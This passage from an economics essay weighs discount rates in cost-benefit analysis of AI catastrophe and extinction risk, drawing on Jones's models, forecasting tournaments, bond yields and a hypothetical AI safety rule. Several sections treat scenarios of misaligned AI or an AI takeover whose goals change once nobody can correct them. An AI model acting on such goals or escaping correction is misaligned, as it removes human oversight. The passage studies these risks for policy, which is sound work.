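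A government also has to choose one amount before it knows which simulation is closest to reality, so the average of the best amounts might not be the best single choice. In a simple case where safety spending is equally likely to work as in the baseline or to do nothing, the best single commitment is 8.3% of GDP, close to the 7.9% average of the best amounts for the two outcomes.

Jones recommends spending less than his average estimates. In the published version, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most cases, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion. In his slides, he says that spending about $100 billion is straightforward to justify. The smaller figures are easier to defend because the first dollars spent probably buy the most safety.

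Jones's model takes AI's development as given and estimates only how much to spend on making it safer. He dealt with whether the growth from AI is worth the risk in an earlier paper. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. If some misaligned systems would have reasons to leave people alone, the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of building a misaligned system.

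### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2022 the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who had strong records of predicting events.

The post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the forecasts. Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

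| By | AI catastrophe, superforecasters | AI catastrophe, domain experts | AI extinction, superforecasters | AI extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by 2050 is 37 times as high. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a wider gap in a later project with 22 participants. The people most concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

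The tournament's short-term questions have not shown which group is right. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI, but the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

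Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used the same 10% threshold for catastrophe. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert forecast is a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median forecasts are 1%, 5% and 10%. The survey and the tournament had different participants and different questions, so comparing their forecasts doesn't show a trend.

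Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, since published by Grace and Korzekwa (2025), in which the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers were concerned. Her reply justifies doing the survey, but it doesn't make the median reliable enough to base a budget on.

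### Putting the forecasts into the calculations

In Jones's model, the tournament's extinction forecasts for 2050 lead to very different levels of spending. If the danger is 20 years away and his other assumptions are unchanged, the domain experts' forecast of 1.1% justifies spending about 11% of GDP a year, while the superforecasters' 0.03% justifies no spending.

At a 1% discount rate, the 2026 forecasts also justify spending in the rapid scenario but not in the slow one. In the rapid scenario, a 5% chance that at least 10% of people die gives each person at least a 0.5% risk of death, which justifies spending about 6% of GDP a year in the same version of the model. In the slow scenario, the minimum risk is 0.1%, and the best amount is zero. Raising the discount rate to 7% makes it zero in the rapid scenario too. But these results use minimum death tolls, and a catastrophe that killed half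 of humanity would justify spending in both scenarios at the 1% rate.

The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's programme would pay for itself with a much smaller reduction in risk. The table shows what share of the risk it would have to remove if a catastrophe killed 10% of Americans and the other assumptions stayed the same.

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 | Share to remove at 7% | Share to remove at 2% |
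|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (superforecasters, 2022) | 85% | 53% |
| 0.08% (experts, slow progress, 2026) | 11% | 7% |
| 0.35% (domain experts, 2022) | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 1% (experts, rapid progress, 2026) | 0.9% | 0.5% |

To be worthwhile, spending must remove a minimum share of the risk. That share varies by a factor of about 1.6 between the two discount rates and by a factor of 100 between the forecasts. A $10 billion plan looks worthwhile under three of the four forecasts at either rate. It looks doubtful under the 2022 superforecasters' estimate, because it would have to remove most of the risk, which almost no programme could do.

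When the danger is further away, the discount rate starts to matter almost as much as the choice of forecaster. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the superforecasters' 0.73% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and finds that removing one hundredth of that risk is worth $8.4 billion to the United States at a 3% discount rate. The benefit would be about $11 billion at 2% and $2.9 billion at 7%, a nearly fourfold difference. Using the domain experts' 5% chance of catastrophe instead would multiply the benefit by about seven.

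AI's dangers may well be decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. Some disasters, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, could come much earlier, so no single date applies to all AI risks.

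### Adding later generations

Both calculations so far leave out most of the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Jones tests a modest change by adding one future generation as large as the present one, and he values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across his simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%.

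How many later generations to count depends partly on the discount rate. If equally large generations arrive every 30 years after the danger, forever, then at a rate of about 2.3% the first counts for half as much as a generation alive at the time of the danger, the second for a quarter, and so on, so all of them together count as one. Jones's choice of a single generation is therefore close to what an ordinary government rate would give.

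The next table applies each rate both to the wait for the danger and to these later generations, keeping Jones's other assumptions.

| Discount rate | Best spending, people now alive | Best spending, with later generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.8% of GDP | 30.1% of GDP |
| 3% | 13.7% of GDP | 24.9% of GDP |
| 7% | 9.6% of GDP | 13.3% of GDP |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% raises recommended spending by about half if only people alive today count, and more than doubles it if later generations count too. At a zero rate, the total value of later generations is infinite, so under the model almost any amount of spending would be justified as long as it still reduced the risk.

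Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on that kind of result. If losing all future generations were an overwhelming moral loss, governments might have to build underground colonies, pay researchers not to work on risky technology and cut pensions to fund these measures. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't impose it. They would let governments fund extra protection for the distant future, such as refuges, up to the amount people today are willing to pay.

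Some longtermists reply that caring about future people doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, since a moral view can also limit what one generation owes another. That is a fair answer, but an official would still need to know the limit. Shulman and Thornley's approach at least gives a number, based on what people now alive would pay.

In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), three economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan took the opposite approach and counted all generations equally. Their short review of earlier benefit-cost studies, most of which deal with a single danger, cites a median benefit of about four dollars for each dollar spent on reducing ordinary disaster risks. It also cites Jones, as well as Shulman and Thornley, as support for spending more on preventing catastrophes.

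The economists' own simulation halves the yearly risk of extinction from all causes involving humans for each year from 2026 to 2125. It runs for up to 1.6 million years with no discounting. At the levels of risk they consider plausible, humanity survives 35 to 49 years longer on average, which adds 296 billion to 412 billion years of human life.

They value each of those years at world output per person, about $13,138. Multiplying these figures gives benefits of $3,900 trillion to $5,400 trillion, but the published totals are $1,315 trillion to $1,831 trillion in one paragraph and $3,582 trillion to $4,988 trillion in the next. The dollar figures are therefore unreliable.

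The economists also tried ordinary discount rates, but any rate above 0.0001% produced negative benefits at some levels of risk. They attribute this to the long horizon and the way the model adjusts probabilities to fit it. The model leaves out the cost of halving the risk of extinction, so halving it can't make people worse off. The negative benefits are therefore a fault in the model and not an argument against discounting.

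If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a policy that halves it for a century adds about 49 years of world output without discounting, worth roughly $5,500 trillion at today's level. A 3% discount rate cuts that benefit by 99%, to about half a year of output, or nearly $60 trillion. The same rate removes only about a quarter of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme.

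## Models that weigh AI growth against extinction

If powerful AI would make people much richer but might kill everyone, society could ask whether to build it at all before deciding how much to spend on AI safety. Some economists have modelled that choice by comparing a future with AI to one without it. A high discount rate shrinks both the loss from a distant extinction and the gains from distant growth, so it can favour either choice.

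### Jones's simple model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that society can run for as many years as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance h that everyone dies. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−hT). To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the higher amount forever. A planner chooses T to maximise:

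expected welfare = e^(−hT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / δ

Here N is the number of people, u is the welfare one person gets from a year's consumption, and δ is again pure time preference. Dividing by δ turns an endless yearly flow into a present value. The planner should keep the AI running as long as:

h × v(c) ≤ g

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain.

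Neither N nor δ appears in this rule. The gain and the loss start on the same day and last forever, so any discount rate shrinks them by the same proportion.

Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner in the model should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on μ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

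| μ | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a μ of 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to make the survivors 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner doesn't turn the AI on at any of these values of μ, because a year of life is already worth too much. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

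### The risk worth taking for unlimited wealth

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI or doesn't. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, but the growth comes gradually, so the discount rate no longer cancels out. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting in two cases, one where AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and one where it makes consumption infinite immediately. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

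| μ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When μ is above 1, consumption can raise a year's welfare only up to a limit. With a μ of 2 and Jones's value of life, a year of life today scores 6 on a scale where death is zero, and the limit is 7, so even infinite consumption would add only a sixth. This limit doesn't apply to gains from longer lives, because they add years instead of making each year richer.

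For infinite consumption without longer lives, the highest acceptable risk is:

1 / (1 + (μ − 1)v₀) × 1 / (1 + (μ − 1)g₀/D)

Here v₀ is today's value of a year of life and g₀ is growth without AI. The effective discount rate, D, is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. With μ = 2 and D = 2%, the formula gives 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.

The next table uses a μ of 2 and infinite consumption. Its last row applies Jones's formulas at a higher rate than he used.

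| Effective discount rate without AI | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 19% |

If AI brings only wealth, a patient planner accepts less risk than an impatient one. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually take people close to the ceiling anyway, so there is little reason to gamble on getting there sooner. If AI also lengthens lives, a patient planner accepts far more risk, because the extra years of life keep accumulating.

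These rates apply to welfare, not money. With a μ of 2 and growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule adds four percentage points, so the 2% row corresponds to discounting money at 6%.

The 91% figure is hard to take as advice. It comes from adding up everyone's welfare, so a larger future population can offset a high chance of extinction. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who counts every year of life equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. In his models, a 10% chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people would disagree.

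A post that extends Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers another option, a six-month pause that cuts the later yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause delays the gains from AI, but a lower discount rate reduces the loss from that delay. In the post's examples, the pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3% or lowers it by around 0.4%. The pause helps only when μ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk.

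### Certain extinction at a later date

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) consider dangers that arrive later. They compare an economy that people control, which grows at 1.75% a year, with one that AI has taken over, which grows much faster. The AI's goals might conflict with human survival from the start, or they might be compatible with it at first and change later, when nobody can correct them.

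In the baseline case, AI raises growth to 30%, μ is 1.5 and pure time preference is 3%. With these values, the planner accepts an AI takeover only under strict conditions.

| What the takeover brings | The planner accepts it if |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction on a known date | The date is at least 196 years away |
| One risk of immediate extinction | The risk is below 0.28% |
| A 0.003% immediate risk, then a possible extinction after 50 years | The chance of the later extinction is below 1.2% |
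| A yearly risk that keeps rising as people get richer | Never |
| A yearly risk that rises to a fixed limit | The limit is below 0.009% |

In the first case, the choice depends on whether the planner discounts future welfare. If humanity would otherwise last forever, its undiscounted welfare is infinite, while any future that ends has only finite welfare. A planner who doesn't discount would therefore reject any option that ends in certain extinction, even if it brought a million years of luxury first.

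With a positive discount rate, early gains from AI can outweigh the later loss from extinction. Suppose welfare is 1 a year forever without AI, and 2 a year with AI until everyone dies in year T. The two futures are equally good when e^(−δT) = 1/2, so T is 139 years at a discount rate δ of 0.5% and 23 years at 3%. Growiec and Prettner get a much longer T at 3% because they find that, with a μ of 1.5, the wealth from AI falls far short of doubling welfare.

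The effect of discounting on the immediate risk is less obvious. In these results AI growth is 30%.

| Pure time preference | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, μ = 1.5 | Acceptable immediate risk, μ = 1 | Acceptable immediate risk, μ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% |

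Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk, since survivors would enjoy growing wealth for a long time. This holds in their results when μ is 1, but at 1.5, the value they prefer, the most patient planner accepts the least risk because ordinary growth eventually brings people near the ceiling.

Their planner is much stricter than Jones's mainly because it places a higher value on life. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With a μ of 1.5, people would then already have more than 99% of the welfare that any amount of wealth could bring, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones calibrates to the value of a statistical life and uses six years. Using his figure in their baseline raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28%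 to about 16%. No discount rate they tried makes nearly as much difference at that μ.

They also estimate what society would pay for safety if it couldn't stop AI. With a μ of 1, it would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. Raising pure time preference from 3% to 5% lowers the first figure only to 81%, but the second to 27%. These estimates assume an economy growing at 30% a year, where giving up 87.5% of consumption sets people back about seven years, so they are a poor guide to what a government could ask of taxpayers now.

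### A yearly chance of extinction as a discount rate

Humanity faces some risk of extinction even without AI, for example from asteroids or engineered pandemics. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant h, humanity lasts 1/h years on average, so the comparison no longer involves an infinite expected future.

It also changes the discount rate. If the chance is constant, humanity survives to year t with probability e^(−ht). Pure time preference multiplies welfare in that year by e^(−δt), and the two effects combine:

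e^(−δt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(δ+h)t)

A constant risk of extinction therefore has exactly the same effect as extra pure time preference, and the Ramsey rule becomes r = δ + h + μg. If δ and h are both 0.5%, welfare a century away counts for 37% of its full value, compared with 61% without the extinction risk. The reasoning behind the British L term is sound on this point.

The shortcut fails for a policy that changes h. Growiec and Prettner state that their results hold with added background risk only if the decision about AI doesn't change that risk. A rule meant to prevent extinction cannot meet this condition.

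Suppose δ is 0.5%, h is 1%, and a rule would permanently cut h to 0.5%. If welfare stays at 1 a year, the future without the rule is worth 1/(0.5% + 1%), or about 67 years of today's welfare. With the rule, it is worth 1/(0.5% + 0.5%), or 100 years. The rule is therefore worth about 33 years of today's welfare.

An official who keeps using the old discount rate undervalues the rule. Each year the rule removes a 0.5% chance of losing a future worth 67 years, a gain of a third of a year. Discounted forever at the old 1.5%, these gains add up to 22 years, which is a third too low. The calculation is circular because the official values the rule as if people would still face the danger it removes. The error grows as the rule removes more of the risk. If the rule eliminated the risk completely, it would be worth 133 years, but an official using the old rate would calculate only 44.

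The circularity hardly matters for small measures. For a rule that cuts h from 1% to 0.99%, the error is less than 1%. An official who includes h in the discount rate but leaves survival off the list of benefits makes a much worse mistake, because this discounts every later benefit of the rule for the danger without crediting the rule for reducing that danger.

An explicit welfare analysis avoids both mistakes because it discounts only at δ and treats survival as one of the outcomes. It also allows the risk to change over time, which a single discount rate with a constant h does not. Suppose h is 5% and a rule cuts it to 4.9%. If the danger lasts forever, the rule is worth only about a third of a year of welfare, because something else will probably kill everyone soon. If the danger ends after ten years, the same cut is worth about 1.2 years of welfare, because survivors have a long future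 ahead of them.

### What bond yields would do if investors expected AI

Investors face the same choices as the planner, so their expectations about AI should affect interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real long-term rates should rise if markets expect either rapid growth or extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. With a δ of 1% and a μ of 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 2% when growth is 1%, and 31% when growth is 30%.

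Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. When they first made the argument, in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong.

This is a problem for governments that base discount rates on bond yields, as OMB did in 2023. If investors came to expect a 2% yearly chance of extinction, a real yield of 2% would rise to about 4%. An agency that used the new yield would cut the present value of $100 million of benefits 30 years away from $55 million to $31 million. That would be correct for a bridge, since there might be nobody alive to use it. But using the new yield to evaluate a rule that reduces the chance of extinction repeats the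 circular calculation, and makes the rule look worse as investors expect a higher chance of extinction.

If yields rose because investors expected rapid growth, a higher discount rate would make sense for ordinary benefits, as long as the analyst also assumed a richer economy. The analyst can't tell from the yield alone which adjustment to make, because expectations of growth and of extinction both raise it.

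This problem does not affect American agencies for now, because their discount rates are fixed. OMB's thirty-year average would have responded slowly, as would a British rate that ministers review every five years.

### Why the signal is weak

Even a serious chance of human extinction might barely raise bond yields. A 10% chance that nobody is alive in 30 years reduces the present value of a payment due then by 10%, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly yield. A 10% chance of wealth so great that an extra dollar is almost worthless has the same effect. Low yields can therefore rule out that markets confidently expect either outcome, but not that they assign it a modest probability.

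Chow and colleagues list several other reasons why growth might not raise rates. If AI makes the future less certain, people may save more as a precaution. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep extra money useful, they may still want to save before a boom. In the last two cases, a higher risk of extinction would still raise rates.

Growth may also be very unequal. An abstract by Caleb Maresca of New York University, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. There, the two sides of the pension dispute would use discount rates more than 20 percentage points apart.

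The evidence from markets is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 major AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly when users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predicted dates for general AI after a release.

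On the simplest reading, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either doom or abundance, by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that good news about AI progress would do either. Kung and Paron question this reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Their alternative, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, is that faster AI progress improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Another possibility is that AI's gains go to rich households, who save more. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. The kind of release may matter too, since Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models.

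The overall level of yields has also risen. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what 30% growth would imply. That rate was also well above the 2.0% that OMB had forecast for 2026. By August, real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026).

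Investors disagree about why bond yields have risen. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) thinks yields may reflect an expected productivity boom. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which would raise rates even if nobody expected a boom. However, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker housing investment has offset this effect for now. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks blames government deficits, because a fall in AI shares in early November had essentially no effect on long-term yields. One week is weak evidence, and MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reported that yields had tumbled during October's larger sell-off.

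An official who raised the discount rate to match these yields would not know whether the increase reflected future wealth, government debt or fear of extinction. Raising the rate from 2% to 2.75% would still cut the present value of a benefit 30 years away by about a fifth.

### When a high rate favours caution

People who want strict AI rules often prefer a low discount rate, but a low rate supports their case only if the danger comes later than the gains the rules would delay. Two sets of invented numbers illustrate this for a rule that would block a new AI system.

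| | Present value at 2% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| **Early gains, late danger** | | |
| $60 billion of gains lost in year 5 | $54 billion | $43 billion |
| $100 billion of expected harm avoided in year 30 | $55 billion | $13 billion |
| **Early danger, late gains** | | |
| $60 billion of expected harm avoided in year 5 | $54 billion | $43 billion |
| $100 billion of gains lost in year 30 | $55 billion | $13 billion |

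In the first case, the system quickly makes businesses more productive but leaves society dependent on software that might fail decades later. The rule narrowly passes at a 2% discount rate and fails badly at 7%. In the second, the system could help terrorists within a few years, while its main benefit is medical research that takes decades to produce cures. The rule narrowly fails at 2% and passes easily at 7%.

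## One AI safety rule valued under each convention

This section compares the discount rates by applying each to a hypothetical rule. The rule would require AI companies to secure their computer systems and test new models, at a cost of $5 billion a year for ten years, starting in 2027. It would cut the chance of one particular disaster by half a percentage point, for example from 2% to 1.5%.

The disaster, a catastrophe short of extinction, would cost $20 trillion, about two thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. It might cause 700,000 American deaths, valued at about $10 trillion using the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, and another $10 trillion in economic damage. The rule's expected benefit is 0.5% of $20 trillion, or $100 billion, in the year the disaster would have happened.

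American agencies currently test rules at 7% and 3%. The 2% rate comes from OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), since revoked. Freeman and Groom also use 2% as the risk-free part of Britain's new 3% rate. They proposed 1.5% for protection against disasters, and the Institute for Law & AI suggested 0% for some irreversible harms.

| Discount rate | Cost | Benefit if the disaster is in year 5 | Benefit if the disaster is in year 25 |
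|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $35 billion | $71 billion | $18 billion |
| 3% | $43 billion | $86 billion | $48 billion |
| 2% | $45 billion | $91 billion | $61 billion |
| 1.5% | $46 billion | $93 billion | $69 billion |
| 0% | $50 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

These figures assume every payment and loss falls at the end of its year. According to EPA (2024), choosing the start or end of the year seldom matters much, as long as the analyst makes the same choice for costs and benefits.

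If the disaster would come in year 5, the rule passes at every rate, with a benefit about twice its cost. The costs fall evenly over ten years, so on average they arrive halfway through year 6, only half a year after the benefit, and discounting shrinks both by nearly the same proportion. The table understates the case for acting, because money spent in years 6 to 10 can't prevent a disaster in year 5. A five-year version of the rule would give the same protection for half the undiscounted cost.

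If the disaster would come in year 25, the rule has a net cost of $17 billion at a 7% discount rate and a net benefit of only $5 billion at 3%. It breaks even at about 3.6%. The 3.5% rate in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which Britain dropped in October 2026, would have given it a net benefit of less than $1 billion, well within the error of any of the inputs.

### Which date to use

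Both dates have some support in current forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Year 5 of the rule is 2031, a few years after the 2028 date in his forecast.

Year 25 is 2051, close to the median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. The expert panel's median was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel's definition of AGI is much stricter than Legg's. It requires the AI to beat top professionals in all mainly non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

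The experts' range matters as much as their median. They gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming it comes this century. The next table gives the last year in which preventing the disaster would still be worth the rule's cost.

| Discount rate | Last year in which the rule passes |
|---|---|
| 7% | 2041 |
| 3% | 2054 |
| 2% | 2066 |
| 1.5% | 2077 |
| 0% | No limit |

The rule would be justified at all five rates if the disaster came in 2039, but if it came in 2065, the rule would be justified at 2% and not at 3%. The median expert also saw a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so the date by which experts give AGI even odds of arriving is later than 2050, probably in the late 2050s. That later date alone would make the rule fail at 3%, where it now narrowly passes.

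The panel's dates may be too late. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and AI experts underestimated it by less. One of the panel's questions used a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of software task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Underestimating progress over a few months doesn't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong by decades, but it makes the earlier dates harder to dismiss.

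All of these forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain capability, not when it will cause the disaster that the rule is meant to prevent. Terrorists could cause a disaster in 2029 by misusing a model well short of AGI. AGI could also arrive in 2028 and run smoothly until a failure in 2051, or forever. An analyst who uses a median AGI date as the year of the disaster is adding an assumption that none of the forecasters made.

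Since nobody knows when the disaster would come, the analyst should calculate the present value for each possible date and average the results. With a 7% rate and equal chances of year 5 and year 25, the average benefit is $45 billion. Discounting from the average date, year 15, gives only $36 billion because it underweights the early case. At 7%, the rule passes if there is at least a 32% chance that the disaster it prevents would come in year 5 instead of year 25. Two officials who both accept the highest rate can therefore disagree about the rule if one thinks an early disaster is more likely.

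### The same rule with a ten-year limit

Many impact analyses use a ten-year appraisal period. Under that limit, the year 5 results don't change. For a disaster in year 25, the benefit is zero at every discount rate, so the rule shows a net loss equal to its cost.

| Discount rate | Net result over ten years, disaster in year 25 |
|---|---|
| 7% | −$35 billion |
| 3% | −$43 billion |
| 2% | −$45 billion |
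| 1.5% | −$46 billion |
| 0% | −$50 billion |

Under the ten-year limit, a lower rate makes the rule look worse because only the costs are left to discount. Lowering the rate from 7% to 2% without changing that limit would reduce the rule's net present value by $10 billion.

The limit can also make the rule fail when the disaster comes early. The $20 trillion loss might be spread over 20 years, at $1 trillion a year, beginning in year 5. The rule's expected benefit is then $5 billion a year, and a ten-year analysis includes only six of those years. Benefits total $30 billion against costs of $50 billion without discounting, and $18 billion against $35 billion at 7%. If the analysis counts all 20 years of losses, the rule passes at both rates.

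In its 2023 circular, OMB warned against ending an analysis too early and also asked agencies to begin by listing the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year. For this rule, the table would have ten entries of $5 billion and one of $100 billion, so readers could see that a ten-year limit removes the $100 billion entry.

### How large a cut in risk justifies the rule

The weakest number in the example is the half-point cut in risk, which is made up. A real official would have little more evidence for such an estimate. Sunstein (2024) addresses a similar difficulty in financial regulation, where an estimate of benefits may be so speculative that it is preposterous. He recommends that an agency quantify what it can, admit what it can't, and use break-even analysis to decide how to proceed.

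The rule breaks even when the cut in risk equals the present value of its costs divided by the present value of the loss it guards against. At a 3% discount rate, a $20 trillion loss in year 25 has a present value of $9.55 trillion. The costs have a present value of $42.7 billion, so the rule has to cut the chance of the disaster by at least 0.45 percentage points.

| Discount rate | Smallest cut, disaster in year 5 | Smallest cut, disaster in year 25 |
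|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.25 points | 0.95 points |
| 3% | 0.25 points | 0.45 points |
| 2% | 0.25 points | 0.37 points |
| 1.5% | 0.25 points | 0.33 points |
| 0% | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |

The discount rate has almost no effect on the threshold for the early disaster. For the late one, cutting the rate from 7% to 2% lowers the threshold by a factor of 2.6, and cutting it from 7% to zero lowers the threshold by a factor of 3.8.

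Forecasters disagree by far more than that. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) runs its model with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from the AI Futures Project, and again with the 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022. Both groups take the danger seriously, yet their estimates differ by a factor of three. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project with 22 participants gave 0.12%.

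*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question in the survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led had a median answer of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the probability, a bigger change than moving from the 7% official discount rate to the 2% one.

None of these forecasts is about a $20 trillion disaster in 2051, so only the spread between them applies here. But that spread shows whose decision should depend on the discount rate. Someone who puts the chance of the disaster at 0.12% should reject the rule even at a zero rate, because it would need to remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, which is more than the total they think exists. Someone who puts the chance at 75% will probably approve the rule whichever rate is used, since even at 7% it needs to remove only about an eightieth of the risk.

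The discount rate matters to people with intermediate estimates of the risk. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the rule has to remove 19% of the danger to justify its cost at a 7% discount rate, but only 7% of the danger at a 2% rate. If the chance is 1%, which Growiec and Prettner treat as the very bottom of expert opinion, the rule has to remove 95% of the danger at a 7% rate and 37% at a 2% rate. For a programme of tests and security upgrades, a 37% reduction is ambitious and a 95% reduction is close to impossible.

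*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives some reason to worry less about the disagreement. If a pause in AI development cuts the danger by a fixed proportion, changing the starting probability changes the modeled level of risk but not how the safety policies compare. So officials might agree on which safety measure is best while disagreeing about whether any is worth $5 billion a year.

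### Paying costs at one rate and collecting benefits at another

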